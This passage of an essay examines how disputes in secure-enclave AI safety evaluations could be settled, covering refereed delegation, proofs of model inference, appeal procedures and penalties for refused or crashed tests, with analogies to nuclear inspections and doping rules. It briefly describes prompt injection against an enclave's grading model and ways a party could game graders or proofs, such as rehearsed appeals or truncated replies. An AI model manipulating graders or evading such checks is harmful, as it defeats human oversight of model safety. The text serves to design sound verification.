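A complaint about the inputs is usually the easiest to judge, because the adjudicator can compare the enclave's signed hashes with the parties' commitments. A match shows that the enclave used the committed file, but not that the developer committed to the right one. A developer who committed to an old version by mistake should probably pay for a new run, with the old score kept on record.

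### Finding the first disagreement

A complaint about the run itself is harder to resolve, because checking it seems to require repeating the whole computation. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) showed how to avoid this in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, with a method now called refereed delegation. A client gives the same program to several servers. If their results differ, a referee with little computing power can work out which is right, as long as at least one server is honest.

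Suppose two servers start from the same state, run a million steps and end with different results. After every step, each server has committed to a hash of its state, meaning everything in its memory. The referee asks both for the hash after step 500,000. If the hashes match, the servers diverged later; otherwise, they had diverged by then. Each question halves the range, and 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, so 20 questions leave a single step where the servers agree on the state before it but not after it. The referee runs that step to see which server is wrong.

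A cheating server can lie about intermediate hashes, but this only changes where the search ends. An honest server's hashes are correct at every step, so wherever the two first disagree, the cheater has claimed a false result for a step that the referee can check. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), describes a prototype for Windows programs, called Quin, that worked on commercial cloud servers.

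An evaluation starts without a second server, and neither party can repeat the test alone because the developer lacks the questions and the evaluator lacks the weights. They would have to send the same committed files to a second enclave, preferably on a neutral host, and compare the two runs. If a fault or an attack affected both enclaves in the same way, the results would match and the referee would not detect the problem.

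### Verde

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted refereed delegation to machine learning. An AI model's computation consists of operators, such as multiplying two matrices, whose outputs feed into later operators. When two servers disagree about a training run, the referee first finds the training step where they diverged, and then the operator within that step. In an evaluation, the referee would first find the token where the two runs diverged. In Verde, the servers send all the hashes at once because, with fewer than 100 checkpoints, this is quicker than searching by halves.

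The referee may not have to compute anything. If the servers disagree about which operator comes next, the referee looks it up in the agreed description of the model. If they disagree about a weight, each must prove that its version belongs to the original commitment, which only the honest server can do. The referee runs the operator only if the servers agree on everything except its output. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the whole model.

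The guarantee is weaker if every server cheats. The referee then exposes all but one of them and accepts the last one's false result.

### Rounding differences between GPUs

Refereed delegation assumes that two honest runs agree to the last bit, but on GPUs they often don't. Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions can change a sum. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 leaves 0, whereas subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. GPUs divide long sums among many processors, and different GPU models divide them differently.

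Solberg (2026) notes in *Sable* that even the number of requests a GPU handles together can change the result, and that one changed token can alter every token after it. A referee who treated any difference as cheating could therefore rule against an honest party because of a rounding error.

Arun and colleagues' solution is RepOps, a library of operators that always add numbers in the same order. When multiplying matrices, RepOps computes many entries of the product in parallel, but adds the terms within each entry in a fixed order. On A100 GPUs, RepOps added 58% to the running time of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 98% to that of an 8-billion-parameter one. On the older T4, it added 218% for the smaller model.

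These figures probably understate the overhead for a leading model. RepOps supports only 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU, while companies usually spread large models over several GPUs and run them at lower precision, which is faster.

The parties could instead use the same GPU model, software and settings for both runs. That may make the results match, but a flaw in that chip could corrupt both runs. A chip from another manufacturer would provide better evidence against tampering, but would need something like RepOps to make the results match.

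Another approach is to tolerate small differences. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a proof system that checks random blocks of a model's computation and accepts each one that falls within a calculated rounding error. Under the default settings, a provider can skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. This may be adequate for a customer who suspects that a provider has switched to a cheaper model, but replacing a few tokens could turn a harmful answer into a harmless one. Lowering both limits to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the work of proving about 6.6-fold, and a 10% limit is still too loose for a safety test.

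### Keeping the disputed step secret

Verde's referee knows the model and the data, so it can ask for the inputs to the disputed operator. In a double-blind evaluation, those inputs would include part of the model and numbers derived from a secret question. One matrix in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model can contain about 59 million weights, or 0.7% of the total.

The adjudicator could have an enclave check the operator instead:

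1. During the original run, the enclave hashes the inputs and output of every operator. It signs a hash of the whole list together with the score, and saves the list.
2. After a complaint, both parties send their files to a second enclave on a neutral machine. It checks the files against the commitments and repeats the run.
3. The adjudicator compares the two lists and finds the first operator whose output differs.
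4. The second enclave encrypts that operator's inputs and sends them to a third enclave, which the adjudicator has chosen. Both runs recorded the same hashes for these inputs, so the third enclave can check them.
5. The third enclave runs the operator and reports which of the two recorded outputs is correct.

The original enclave has to save the list before it shuts down. With 500 operators per token and a million tokens, the output hashes alone would take 16 gigabytes, which is easy to store. Each hash should also cover a secret key that the parties give to the first two enclaves, so that the adjudicator cannot find a grade by trying every possibility.

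For a short evaluation, a third complete run might be simpler. But checking one operator lets the third enclave run without a GPU or the developer's software, so fewer things could be wrong with it.

An adjudicator who trusts no enclave could narrow the dispute further. If one entry of a matrix product is a sum of 4,096 terms, 12 more questions reduce the disagreement to one multiplication and one addition. The adjudicator would then see one weight, one intermediate value and a running total, which reveal almost nothing. But the original enclave could answer those questions only if it were still running or had saved far more hashes.

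A party could also block the second run by claiming to have lost its files. The agreement should therefore require both sides to keep their files until the complaint period ends, and a party that loses its files should no longer be allowed to complain.

### The falling cost of zero-knowledge proofs

A party could instead prove in zero knowledge that the committed model produced a given answer. In 2024, *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* used such proofs to answer auditors' questions about image classifiers and simple recommendation systems whose weights and training data stayed secret. Such proofs were then impractical for most language models. In February 2025, Arun and colleagues still estimated that producing a proof took at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program.

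Two systems from November 2026, FlashProve and Solberg's Sable, have reduced this to less than 100 times. Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), it lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from that model. The table compares both systems with the 2024 system zkLLM, using figures from Solberg, Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

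| System | Model | Time to prove | Proof size | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one inference | 0.18 MB | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens | 19 MB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | No |

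The two new systems depend on powerful GPUs. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving on 32 CPU threads without a GPU takes 104 to 526 seconds for versions of GPT-2 with only 16 tokens of text.

FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100. At that speed, a test with 1,000 prompts and answers of 1,024 tokens each would take about 2.6 hours to prove. Each proof takes 21 seconds to check on a single processor thread, so a 24-thread machine could check all of them in about 15 minutes. FlashProve's published results cover windows of only 1,024 tokens, so they don't show how it would perform on tests in which a model works for hours and produces millions of tokens.

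An adjudicator should also check what a proof covers. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, points out that by default each FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most likely one to follow the given text. An optional mode checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. A truncated reply also passes, so a developer could leave out a harmful ending. Sable checks the whole reply, including where it stops, but Solberg warns that Sable would leak a secret model's weights after about 20,000 proofs.

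The proofs also apply to a whole-number version of the model, while companies normally run models with rounded decimals. Solberg reports that the top-ranked next token in FlashProve's version differed from the original's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If the differences were independent, even the lower rate would let a 100-token answer match the original only about once in 1,100 cases. Song objects that an honest provider may therefore be unable to prove an answer that its ordinary model gave.

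An evaluation can avoid this by running the whole-number version from the start. Whole-number addition gives the same result in any order, so this would also remove the rounding problem in refereed delegation. On general knowledge and mathematics tests, Sable's whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. A developer could still object that the tested model differs slightly from the one it sells. That objection would be reasonable if the model failed by one percentage point, so the parties should settle the matter before the run.

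Whoever makes the proof normally needs both the weights and the prompt, and no party to a double-blind evaluation has both. After a complaint, the adjudicator can pick a few questions at random for the evaluator to reveal to the developer, who then proves what its committed model answers. If somebody falsified 10% of the answers, 22 random questions would have a 90% chance of exposing at least one. The developer can train on the revealed questions afterwards, so the evaluator should not use them again. This works well when the evaluator doubts the answers. A developer who wants to overturn a score also has a reason to produce the proofs, but one defending a false score may refuse, and the agreement should count a refusal against the developer.

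*Towards Verifiable AI* proposes a much quicker check that follows random paths through the model. Committing to all the intermediate values takes about 6 milliseconds, and checking a proof takes 12. But each proof includes some of the model's weights, so an enclave would have to check it in a double-blind evaluation.

### How Auditor-in-a-Box handles appeals

Repeating a run or proving that it executed correctly does not help if the program's grade was bad, because a repeat gives the same grade. Auditor-in-a-Box, a prototype from July 2026, has an appeal procedure for such complaints. It runs an openly available language model in an enclave to examine one party's private data on behalf of the other.

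The parties first agree on and sign a plan that lists the inputs, the processing steps and the permitted outputs. Each step is either code or a prompt for a specific language model. The enclave runs only this plan. In the prototype's example, a user uploads chat messages, and an AI company may ask only what share of them concerns work. One step checks that the company's question is within the agreed scope, the next classifies the messages, and the last two check the output for personal details before releasing the totals.

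In an evaluation, the plan could contain the grading prompt. A developer that has signed the plan has little basis for complaining later that the standard was too strict, but can still argue that the grader misapplied it.

If the language model flags something by mistake, the data owner has a limited time to appeal. The owner can correct the data slightly, for example by fixing a typo that misled the model, and have the enclave rerun the check. Or the owner can propose a second question whose answer would show that the flag was wrong. If the model flags a message for mentioning a public figure, but the name is actually a product's codename, the second question could ask whether other messages use the name that way. The enclave evaluates both kinds of appeal under signed prompts, so the other party never sees the underlying data.

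A public ledger records each rejected query and the outcome of every appeal. When an appeal succeeds, a language model in the enclave adds a summary of a few words, such as "Corrected a misspelled name." An honest party's record should show an occasional appeal that succeeds at the first attempt, while a party that keeps changing its data until the model accepts it leaves a series of rejections.

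### Can appeals settle nearly any dispute?

The prototype's designers claim that they can. They argue that evidence against a flag exists exactly when the flag is wrong, and that the flagged party then has every reason to produce it. This reasoning is convincing for the product codename, where the dispute is about a fact and the data contains the answer.

Appeals work less well in a double-blind evaluation because the developer can't see the answers the grader flagged, so it doesn't know what to correct. The evaluator could show the developer those answers, but they would often reveal the questions. It might be better for the developer to supply a program that reads the flagged answers and writes the appeals inside the enclave, with only the rulings leaving it.

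Corrections also need a narrower scope. It is reasonable to fix a wrong entry in the evaluator's answer key, but not to edit the model's answer until the grader accepts it, because the evaluation is supposed to measure that answer.

Many grading disputes persist even when both sides have all the facts. Suppose a model explains the general chemistry of explosives but leaves out the quantities. Both sides can agree on what the answer says and still disagree about whether it is dangerous. Asking a second question, such as whether the answer would help a beginner, only shifts the dispute to which question to ask. The evaluator must sign the prompt before the enclave will run it, and may reasonably refuse.

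The argument also covers only false alarms, because a developer will appeal when the grader flags a harmless answer but has no reason to report a harmful one that the grader missed. The designers suggest making the grader more sensitive, since appeals can remove the extra false alarms. In an evaluation, it would be fairer to let the evaluator appeal too, because otherwise every successful appeal moves the score in the developer's favour.

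A party can get a baseless appeal past an imperfect grader by trying repeatedly. If the grader accepts 5% of baseless appeals, a party that tries 20 different ones has a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted. The ledger would show the failed attempts only if the party made them in the enclave. Because the language model is openly available, a party that knows the data can test appeals on its own computer and submit only the version that works, and its public record would then look like an honest party's.

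The designers recognise this danger for prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in the data manipulate the model. They suggest that the enclave choose at random among several models, so that an attack has to work on all of them to succeed reliably. The same defence should make rehearsed appeals less reliable. An appeal that works on one of four models would succeed a quarter of the time, and the ledger would record most of the failures.

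Each plan has its own ledger, so a party with an embarrassing record could sign a new plan with the same counterparty and start again with a clean record. Readers should therefore look at all the plans a party has signed. The parties should also limit the number of appeals in advance, since each ruling reveals a little about the private data.

Disputes about the standard itself probably need human judges. The evaluator could show the disputed answers to a small panel that both sides accept, with proof that the enclave produced them. The panel needs to review the answers only if its rulings could change the outcome. If the limit is 50 harmful answers and the grader found 60, the developer needs at least 10 of those findings overturned. If it disputes only six, the adjudicator can dismiss the appeal without reading any of them.

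### Plans lost in a reboot

Auditor-in-a-Box runs on real enclave hardware, but its designers warn that it is not ready for real data. Anyone can sign in to the demonstration as either party and see both sides' data, and nobody with a reason to cheat has yet tried to break the system.

The prototype also doesn't save plans or users' data, so both may disappear if the enclave reboots. This is a particular problem for appeals because they start after a result exists. A host that expected to lose an appeal could selectively abort it by restarting the machine and destroying the material that the ruling depends on.

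To prevent this, each party should keep the signed plan and its own files, and post a hash of the plan to an outside log before the run. The original enclave could also save the answers on several machines, encrypted under a key split between the developer and the evaluator. A new enclave could then process the appeal if both supplied their halves of the key. A party that refused would forfeit the appeal.

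## Refused inspections in arms control, sport and AI law

Under a rule that a party forfeits its appeal if it withholds a key, nobody has to find out why it withheld the key. The same question of motive arises on a larger scale when a developer refuses an evaluation altogether, or when a run it hosts stops partway. Nuclear inspectors, anti-doping authorities and courts have long dealt with people who refuse to be examined, and they disagree about how much a refusal proves.

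### North Korea, 1992–93

North Korea's inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, came into force in April 1992. North Korea then declared that it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste from the process. In July 1992, the results began to conflict with the declaration, according to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993).

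Plutonium and waste from the same batch of fuel should have consistent compositions, but these did not. Hans Blix, the agency's director general, called them "two gloves which don't match" in a Security Council briefing that the IAEA (1993) published. There should have been more of each material to match the other. The analysis could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

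Blix explained that waste is much harder to hide than plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. In September 1992 two IAEA officials visited a building near the plant and saw only one storey, which contained military equipment. Satellite pictures taken during construction showed a lower storey, which landscaping had since hidden. Other pictures showed somebody covering a second likely waste site with earth and planting trees on it.

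The IAEA first asked for an informal visit, which it thought North Korea would find easier to accept. North Korea objected that the sites were military and that the agency was relying on third-party information. On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection, which goes beyond routine visits. The agency had never before demanded one at an undeclared site. The IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of member states, backed him on 25 February and asked him to report within a month.

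North Korea replied on 10 March that it could not receive inspectors during a joint US-South Korean military exercise. Two days later it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Leaving takes three months, and Blix pointed out that North Korea still had to admit inspectors in the meantime.

On 1 April the Board found that North Korea was in breach of its agreement because it had refused access that the agreement required. The Board separately found that the IAEA could not verify that no nuclear material had gone into weapons. China and Libya voted against, according to The Independent. The Board did not find that North Korea had diverted plutonium to weapons, although the samples pointed to plutonium that it had not declared.

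An adjudicator in an AI evaluation could make the same distinction, between whether a party broke its promise and whether the model is safe. If a developer signs a promise to proceed and then blocks the test, the adjudicator can find that it broke the promise, and the evaluator can report that it does not know whether the model is safe, without either having to guess the score. The distinction also protects honest parties, because an event such as a flood in the server room may prevent verification when nobody is to blame.

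The findings had little effect on North Korea. According to a United Nations account, the Security Council voted 13 to 0 on 11 May, with China and Pakistan abstaining, but it only called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal. North Korea suspended the withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

### Iran since June 2025

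The Board made the same two findings about Iran on 12 June 2025, in separate paragraphs of the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The breach was Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate with an investigation into nuclear material at undeclared locations. The Board complained that Iran's explanations were not technically credible and that Iran had "sanitized" locations. The Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, according to UN Geneva (2025).

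Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined in. Inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). They have still not seen it, and the IAEA does not know exactly where it is. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency later that month. The IAEA has since been unable to check a stockpile it had estimated at 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade.

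According to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), Iran's foreign ministry says the attacks caused whatever the Board calls non-compliance. The attacks cannot have caused the original breach, because the Board found it the day before the bombing began. The argument is stronger for the bombed sites, where Iran's ambassador to the IAEA called safe access "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

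The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied in a statement published by the UK government (2026) that the IAEA knew of no technical or safety reason to stay away. But the United States was at war with Iran at the time, and Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that nuclear facilities had come under attack again in the war, which began on 28 February 2026. So the danger was not just a pretext, even if Iran also had other reasons for keeping inspectors out.

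Whoever is right about this, the IAEA cannot verify where the uranium is. Iran may have moved it or left it under rubble. An adjudicator can likewise record at once that a run produced no result, and take longer to decide who was responsible. It should also ask who created the obstacle, because an evaluator who cut the power could otherwise accuse the developer of refusing.

The consequences for Iran came slowly. The IAEA's statute obliges the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council, but the Board held back at five meetings to give Iran more time, according to the sponsors of the eventual referral in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran cancelled an agreement on how to resume inspections at the bombed sites after a critical resolution in November 2025. The Board restated both findings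 in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026), which it adopted by 21 votes to 3 on 10 June 2026.

On 9 September 2026, the UN nuclear watchdog's board finally reported Iran to the Security Council, by 23 votes to 3. According to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), this was the first such referral in 20 years, and sanctions are unlikely because Russia and China, which both voted against the referral, can veto them.

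By 19 November, Iran had still not let inspectors into the bombed sites, and the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*). On the same day, Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reported the ambassador's view that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect.

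Fifteen months passed between the finding and the referral, and the referral may lead to nothing. The Board probably had good diplomatic reasons each time it waited. But a developer facing a similar regime could reasonably expect the evaluator to keep extending the deadline and an ally on the deciding body to block any penalty.

### Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention's article *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets any member request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council's members vote against it, as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention, within 12 hours of receiving the request. The council has 41 members and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote, so a state needs 31 allies to stop an inspection, whereas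 Iran needs only one with a veto to stop sanctions.

The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* then allows it up to 36 hours to bring them to the site and 72 hours to argue about the site's boundary. The state must let them in no later than 108 hours after they arrive in the country. With the minimum notice, it can have five days to prepare.

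Within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country, the state has to start recording vehicles leaving the site, which limits what it can do in those five days. The inspectors take over the monitoring when they reach the site. They may inspect departing vehicles, but may not search people or private cars. This makes sense for tonnes of chemicals, but somebody could carry a model's weights out on a drive in their pocket. For an AI evaluation, a commitment to the weights on the day of the request would be much more useful than monitoring the exits.

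The convention provides for "managed access" inside the site. The state can remove papers, cover equipment, log off its computers, and limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. It can also offer the inspectors a random choice of buildings instead of all of them. An enclave that releases only a score is a stricter form of managed access than most.

A state that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in some other way. It may protect national security but may not use this to hide a violation. The inspectors' final report must assess how much access and cooperation they received, so it records any partial refusal. The IAEA made North Korea a similar offer in April 1993, saying it would consider arrangements to protect any military aspects of the two sites, but North Korea still did not let the inspectors in.

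No state has requested a challenge inspection since the convention came into force in 1997, although members have accused one another of violations. The United States has made such accusations, and Cuba has accused the United States over the American base at Guantanamo Bay. Some American officials and outside analysts have worried that challenge inspections will stop deterring violations if no state ever requests one.

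Several things could explain the reluctance. The accuser has to supply the information behind its suspicion, which may expose a source. If the accused state cleans up in five days, the inspection will seem to vindicate it. The accused state may also retaliate by requesting an inspection of the accuser. An evaluator who could test a model only by first accusing its developer would face some of the same problems. Routine tests that imply no suspicion therefore seem a better basis for an AI agreement, with challenge tests as an addition.

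### Refusing a doping test

Under the World Anti-Doping Code, an athlete who has been properly notified commits an offence by refusing to give a sample without "compelling justification". The authorities do not have to show that the athlete took anything. The standard ban under the 2021 code is four years, the same as for deliberately using a steroid. The ban is two years if the athlete failed to give a sample, rather than refusing, and can show that the failure was unintentional.

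The bans for refusing a test and for failing one are equally long, which is important because athletes know what they have taken and can usually predict the laboratory's result. If refusing carried a shorter ban, anyone who expected to fail would refuse.

Sports tribunals accept few excuses for refusing a drug test. The Court of Arbitration for Sport, which hears final appeals, has held that athletes should give a sample whenever it is physically, hygienically and morally possible, even if they object. In 2013 the Serbian tennis player Viktor Troicki skipped a blood test because he felt ill, and said the official had told him he could. He gave blood the next day. The court thought the official should have warned him more clearly, but it still upheld a ban, reducing it from 18 months to 12.

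In 2018 the Chinese swimmer Sun Yang objected that the people testing him lacked proper credentials, and a member of his entourage then used a hammer to smash the container holding his blood. Sun was eventually banned for four years and three months. The first Court of Arbitration for Sport panel to hear the case said he could have left the intact sample with the testers and challenged their credentials afterwards. A Swiss court set aside that panel's decision because of one arbitrator's apparent bias, but the panel's point about the sample still seems right.

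This would be even easier in an enclave evaluation. A developer who thinks the grading code is unfair can let the test run, have the enclave lock the score, and argue about the code while nobody knows the result. If the developer wins, the parties destroy the locked score. Running the test first therefore loses the developer little, unless it is worried about the security of its weights. An objection to the grading should rarely excuse a refusal.

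### Lost evidence in American courts

Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses electronic information it should have kept for a lawsuit because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, and the information can't be restored or replaced. The court may order whatever is needed to cure the harm to the other side. It may presume that the information was unfavourable, or decide the whole case against the party, only if it finds that the party intended to deprive the other side of the information.

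The committee that drafted the current rule in 2015 explained that even gross carelessness does not support the presumption, because a careless party may also lose evidence that favours it. The same reasoning applies to crashes caused by a host's poor maintenance.

Courts sometimes infer that evidence a party failed to keep would have been unfavourable to that party. In Epic Games's antitrust case against Google, the judge found that Google had let employees' chat messages delete themselves after 24 hours when it had a duty to keep them. In 2023 he told the jurors that they could infer that the deleted messages would have been unfavourable to Google.

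That judge had testimony and company policies to rely on, but an adjudicator examining a crashed enclave may have only a log that stops. If the adjudicator had to prove intent before acting, most hosts who deliberately crash a run would avoid any penalty. The milder part of Rule 37(e) is more useful here because it allows the harm to be cured without a finding of intent. For an evaluation, the cure is another run, and whoever was in charge of the machine pays for it.

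### Access under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is closer to the anti-doping code. Article 91 lets the European Commission demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose AI model. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself if these are not enough to assess whether the provider complies with the law, or if the Commission is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU. It can appoint independent experts and request access through a programming interface or by other technical means, including source code.

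Under Article 101, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to give this access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to breaking the Act's other rules for such models, so a provider can't lower its maximum fine by refusing access, though the Commission sets the actual amount case by case.

A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the Commission must hear the provider before fining it. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. These articles penalise the refusal but do not direct the Commission to presume from it that the model is dangerous. That question stays open, as in the IAEA Board's separate findings.

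The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026, so there is little practice to learn from. A private evaluator cannot use them. It can rely only on its contract with the developer, unless the Commission appoints it as an expert.

### How much a crash or a refusal reveals

Suppose that 10% of developers are guilty, in the sense that they know their model would fail and want to hide it. Suppose also that a guilty developer who hosts the run crashes it half the time, and that an innocent developer's run crashes by accident 0.2% of the time. Out of 1,000 developers, 100 are guilty and 50 of them crash the run. Of the 900 innocent ones, about two have a crash. The probability that a developer with a crashed run is guilty is

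(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.002) = 0.05 / 0.0518 ≈ 97%.

Now suppose that half of the 100 guilty developers refuse the test, but so do 20% of the 900 innocent ones, for example because they worry about the security of their model weights. A refusal then raises the probability of guilt from 10% to only 22%, because just 50 of the 230 refusals come from guilty developers.

The innocent rate makes nearly all the difference:

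| What happened | Rate among the guilty | Rate among the innocent | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash on reliable equipment | 50% | 0.2% | 97% |
| Crash on less reliable equipment | 50% | 2% | 74% |
| Crash on poor equipment | 50% | 5% | 53% |
| Refusal, with a good reason to fear for secrets | 50% | 20% | 22% |
| Refusal, after an offer that protects the secrets | 50% | 2% | 74% |

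The last two rows show that managed access is useful even when the other side rejects it. If an enclave, a neutral host and a narrow output would satisfy nine out of ten innocent refusers, refusing despite those protections is much stronger evidence of guilt. This is a reason to protect the weights better before making refusal an offence. It also suggests that North Korea's second refusal, after the offer to protect military secrets, was stronger evidence than the first.

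These results depend on the share of developers assumed to be guilty. If it is only 1%, a crash on reliable equipment raises the probability of guilt to 72%, which is too low to justify a public accusation.

The 50% is also unlikely to stay the same once developers know the rule. If a crash makes observers 97% sure of guilt and a refusal only 22%, guilty developers will stop crashing runs and start refusing them. Even if 90% of them refuse, a refusal raises the probability of guilt only to 33%, because most refusals still come from innocent developers. A rule about crashes therefore needs an accompanying rule about refusals, or it will mostly catch developers whose runs crashed by accident.

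### How often honest runs crash

Meta published detailed failure figures in 2024 for the training of its largest Llama 3 model. The training used 16,384 H100 GPUs and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, an evaluation that uses eight GPUs for ten hours (80 GPU-hours) has about a 0.16% chance of an interruption.

A separate Meta study of two research clusters, both using eight-GPU servers with older A100 chips, found about 6.5 failures per thousand server-days in one cluster and 2.3 in the other. At those rates, the chance of a failure during a ten-hour run on one server is 0.27% in the first cluster and 0.10% in the second. The 0.2% in the example is therefore realistic for a short evaluation on well-run hardware.

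I would not apply it to every run, however.

The figures come from training jobs without enclave protection, and an evaluation adds enclave drivers and grading code that may never have run together. First attempts could easily crash 2% of the time or more.

Long runs are also much more likely to fail. At the Llama 3 rate, a week-long evaluation on 64 GPUs has a 19% chance of an interruption. If guilty developers have accidental failures at the same rate and also crash some runs deliberately, a failed run raises the probability of guilt from 10% to about 26%, only slightly more than a refusal does.

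Rehearsals with a public model could roughly estimate the crash rate of a particular set-up. If 100 rehearsals all finish, the true rate could still be as high as 3% at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 0.2% would take about 1,500 rehearsals without a crash. For most evaluations, the adjudicator will therefore not know how often honest runs crash well enough to convict anyone on a single crash.

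### Why predicting the score is enough

Suppose a developer tests its model on 1,000 public questions and it scores 45%. To pass the evaluation, the model must then score at least 50% on 1,000 secret questions of the same kind and difficulty. Chance gives each score a typical error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the difference between the two scores has a typical error of about 2.2 points. The model would improve by the 5 points it needs to pass about 1% of the time.

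This developer knows before uploading anything that it will almost certainly fail, so no method of fair release affects its decision. It can refuse the test, or host the run and crash it in the first minute, before the timing of the answers reveals anything.

Seeing the result before deciding whether to stop the test helps a developer mainly in close cases. If the model scored 49% on the public questions, it has about a one in three chance of passing, and a developer who could see the score first would gain a lot by stopping only the runs that fail. Fair release prevents this, and also helps when the secret questions differ so much from the public ones that the developer cannot predict the score.

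Unfamiliar questions make it harder for a developer to predict how its model will do, but they cannot prevent prediction entirely, because the developer knows the model better than anyone else does. A more reliable remedy is to require a test of every model before launch, or to have a neutral body pick models at random, so that the developer cannot volunteer only the ones it expects to pass.

The adjudicator can also ask what the developer knew. Article 91 already lets the Commission request a provider's own evaluation results. If a developer's records show that its model scored 45% on similar questions a week before it pulled out, its refusal looks much worse than if the model scored 70%. A developer might avoid keeping such records, so the agreement could require it to run a standard public test and register the score before the secret test.

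### A fair rule for refusals and failed runs

A workable rule could combine parts of all these systems. The numbers below are only examples.

1. **Excuses.** The agreement lists the acceptable reasons for stopping, such as a power cut that outsiders can confirm or a hardware fault. Whoever relies on one has three days to supply evidence. Fear for secrets counts only if the party proposes another way to answer the evaluator's question.
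2. **Objections.** A party that disputes the code, the grading or somebody's credentials must let the run finish. The score stays locked until the adjudicator has ruled.
3. **First failure.** The record shows "no result" and blames nobody. The run restarts automatically with the same inputs, on a neutral machine if possible, and whoever controlled the first machine pays.
4. **Second failure.** An outside engineer examines the equipment and the logs, and the parties run the test a third time on a machine that the engineer approves.
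5. **Third failure or refusal.** Unless the party responsible has an accepted excuse, the adjudicator finds it in breach. If this is the developer, the model may not launch until it completes a test. If it is the evaluator, the developer may choose another evaluator from an agreed list.

The right to a rerun protects an innocent developer better than any argument about probabilities. If honest runs crash 2% of the time for unrelated reasons, three crashes in a row happen about 8 times in a million. For the week-long run with a 19% crash rate, the chance is about 0.7%, high enough that the parties should split the test into shorter parts or allow more attempts. Crashes with a common cause, such as a bug in the grading code, are not independent, so the engineer has to investigate before the third attempt.

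The rerun also helps the evaluator. Once the test moves to a neutral machine, a guilty developer can block it only by refusing, and there are few innocent reasons to refuse at that stage.

A developer found in breach for refusing a test cannot launch, just like one whose model failed, so expecting to fail gives it no reason to refuse. The public record should still say "refused" rather than "failed", because nobody knows the score. The developer can clear the entry by completing the test, as Iran could by admitting the inspectors.

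Each step should take effect on a fixed date unless the adjudicator grants an extension, and the agreement should limit the number of extensions. The IAEA Board needed a majority for each further step against Iran, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention an inspection goes ahead unless a majority votes to stop it. An evaluation agreement can copy the Convention's rule if someone has the authority to stop a launch. Between two governments, there may be no one with that authority, and the strongest penalty may then be that the other side stops allowing tests of its own models.
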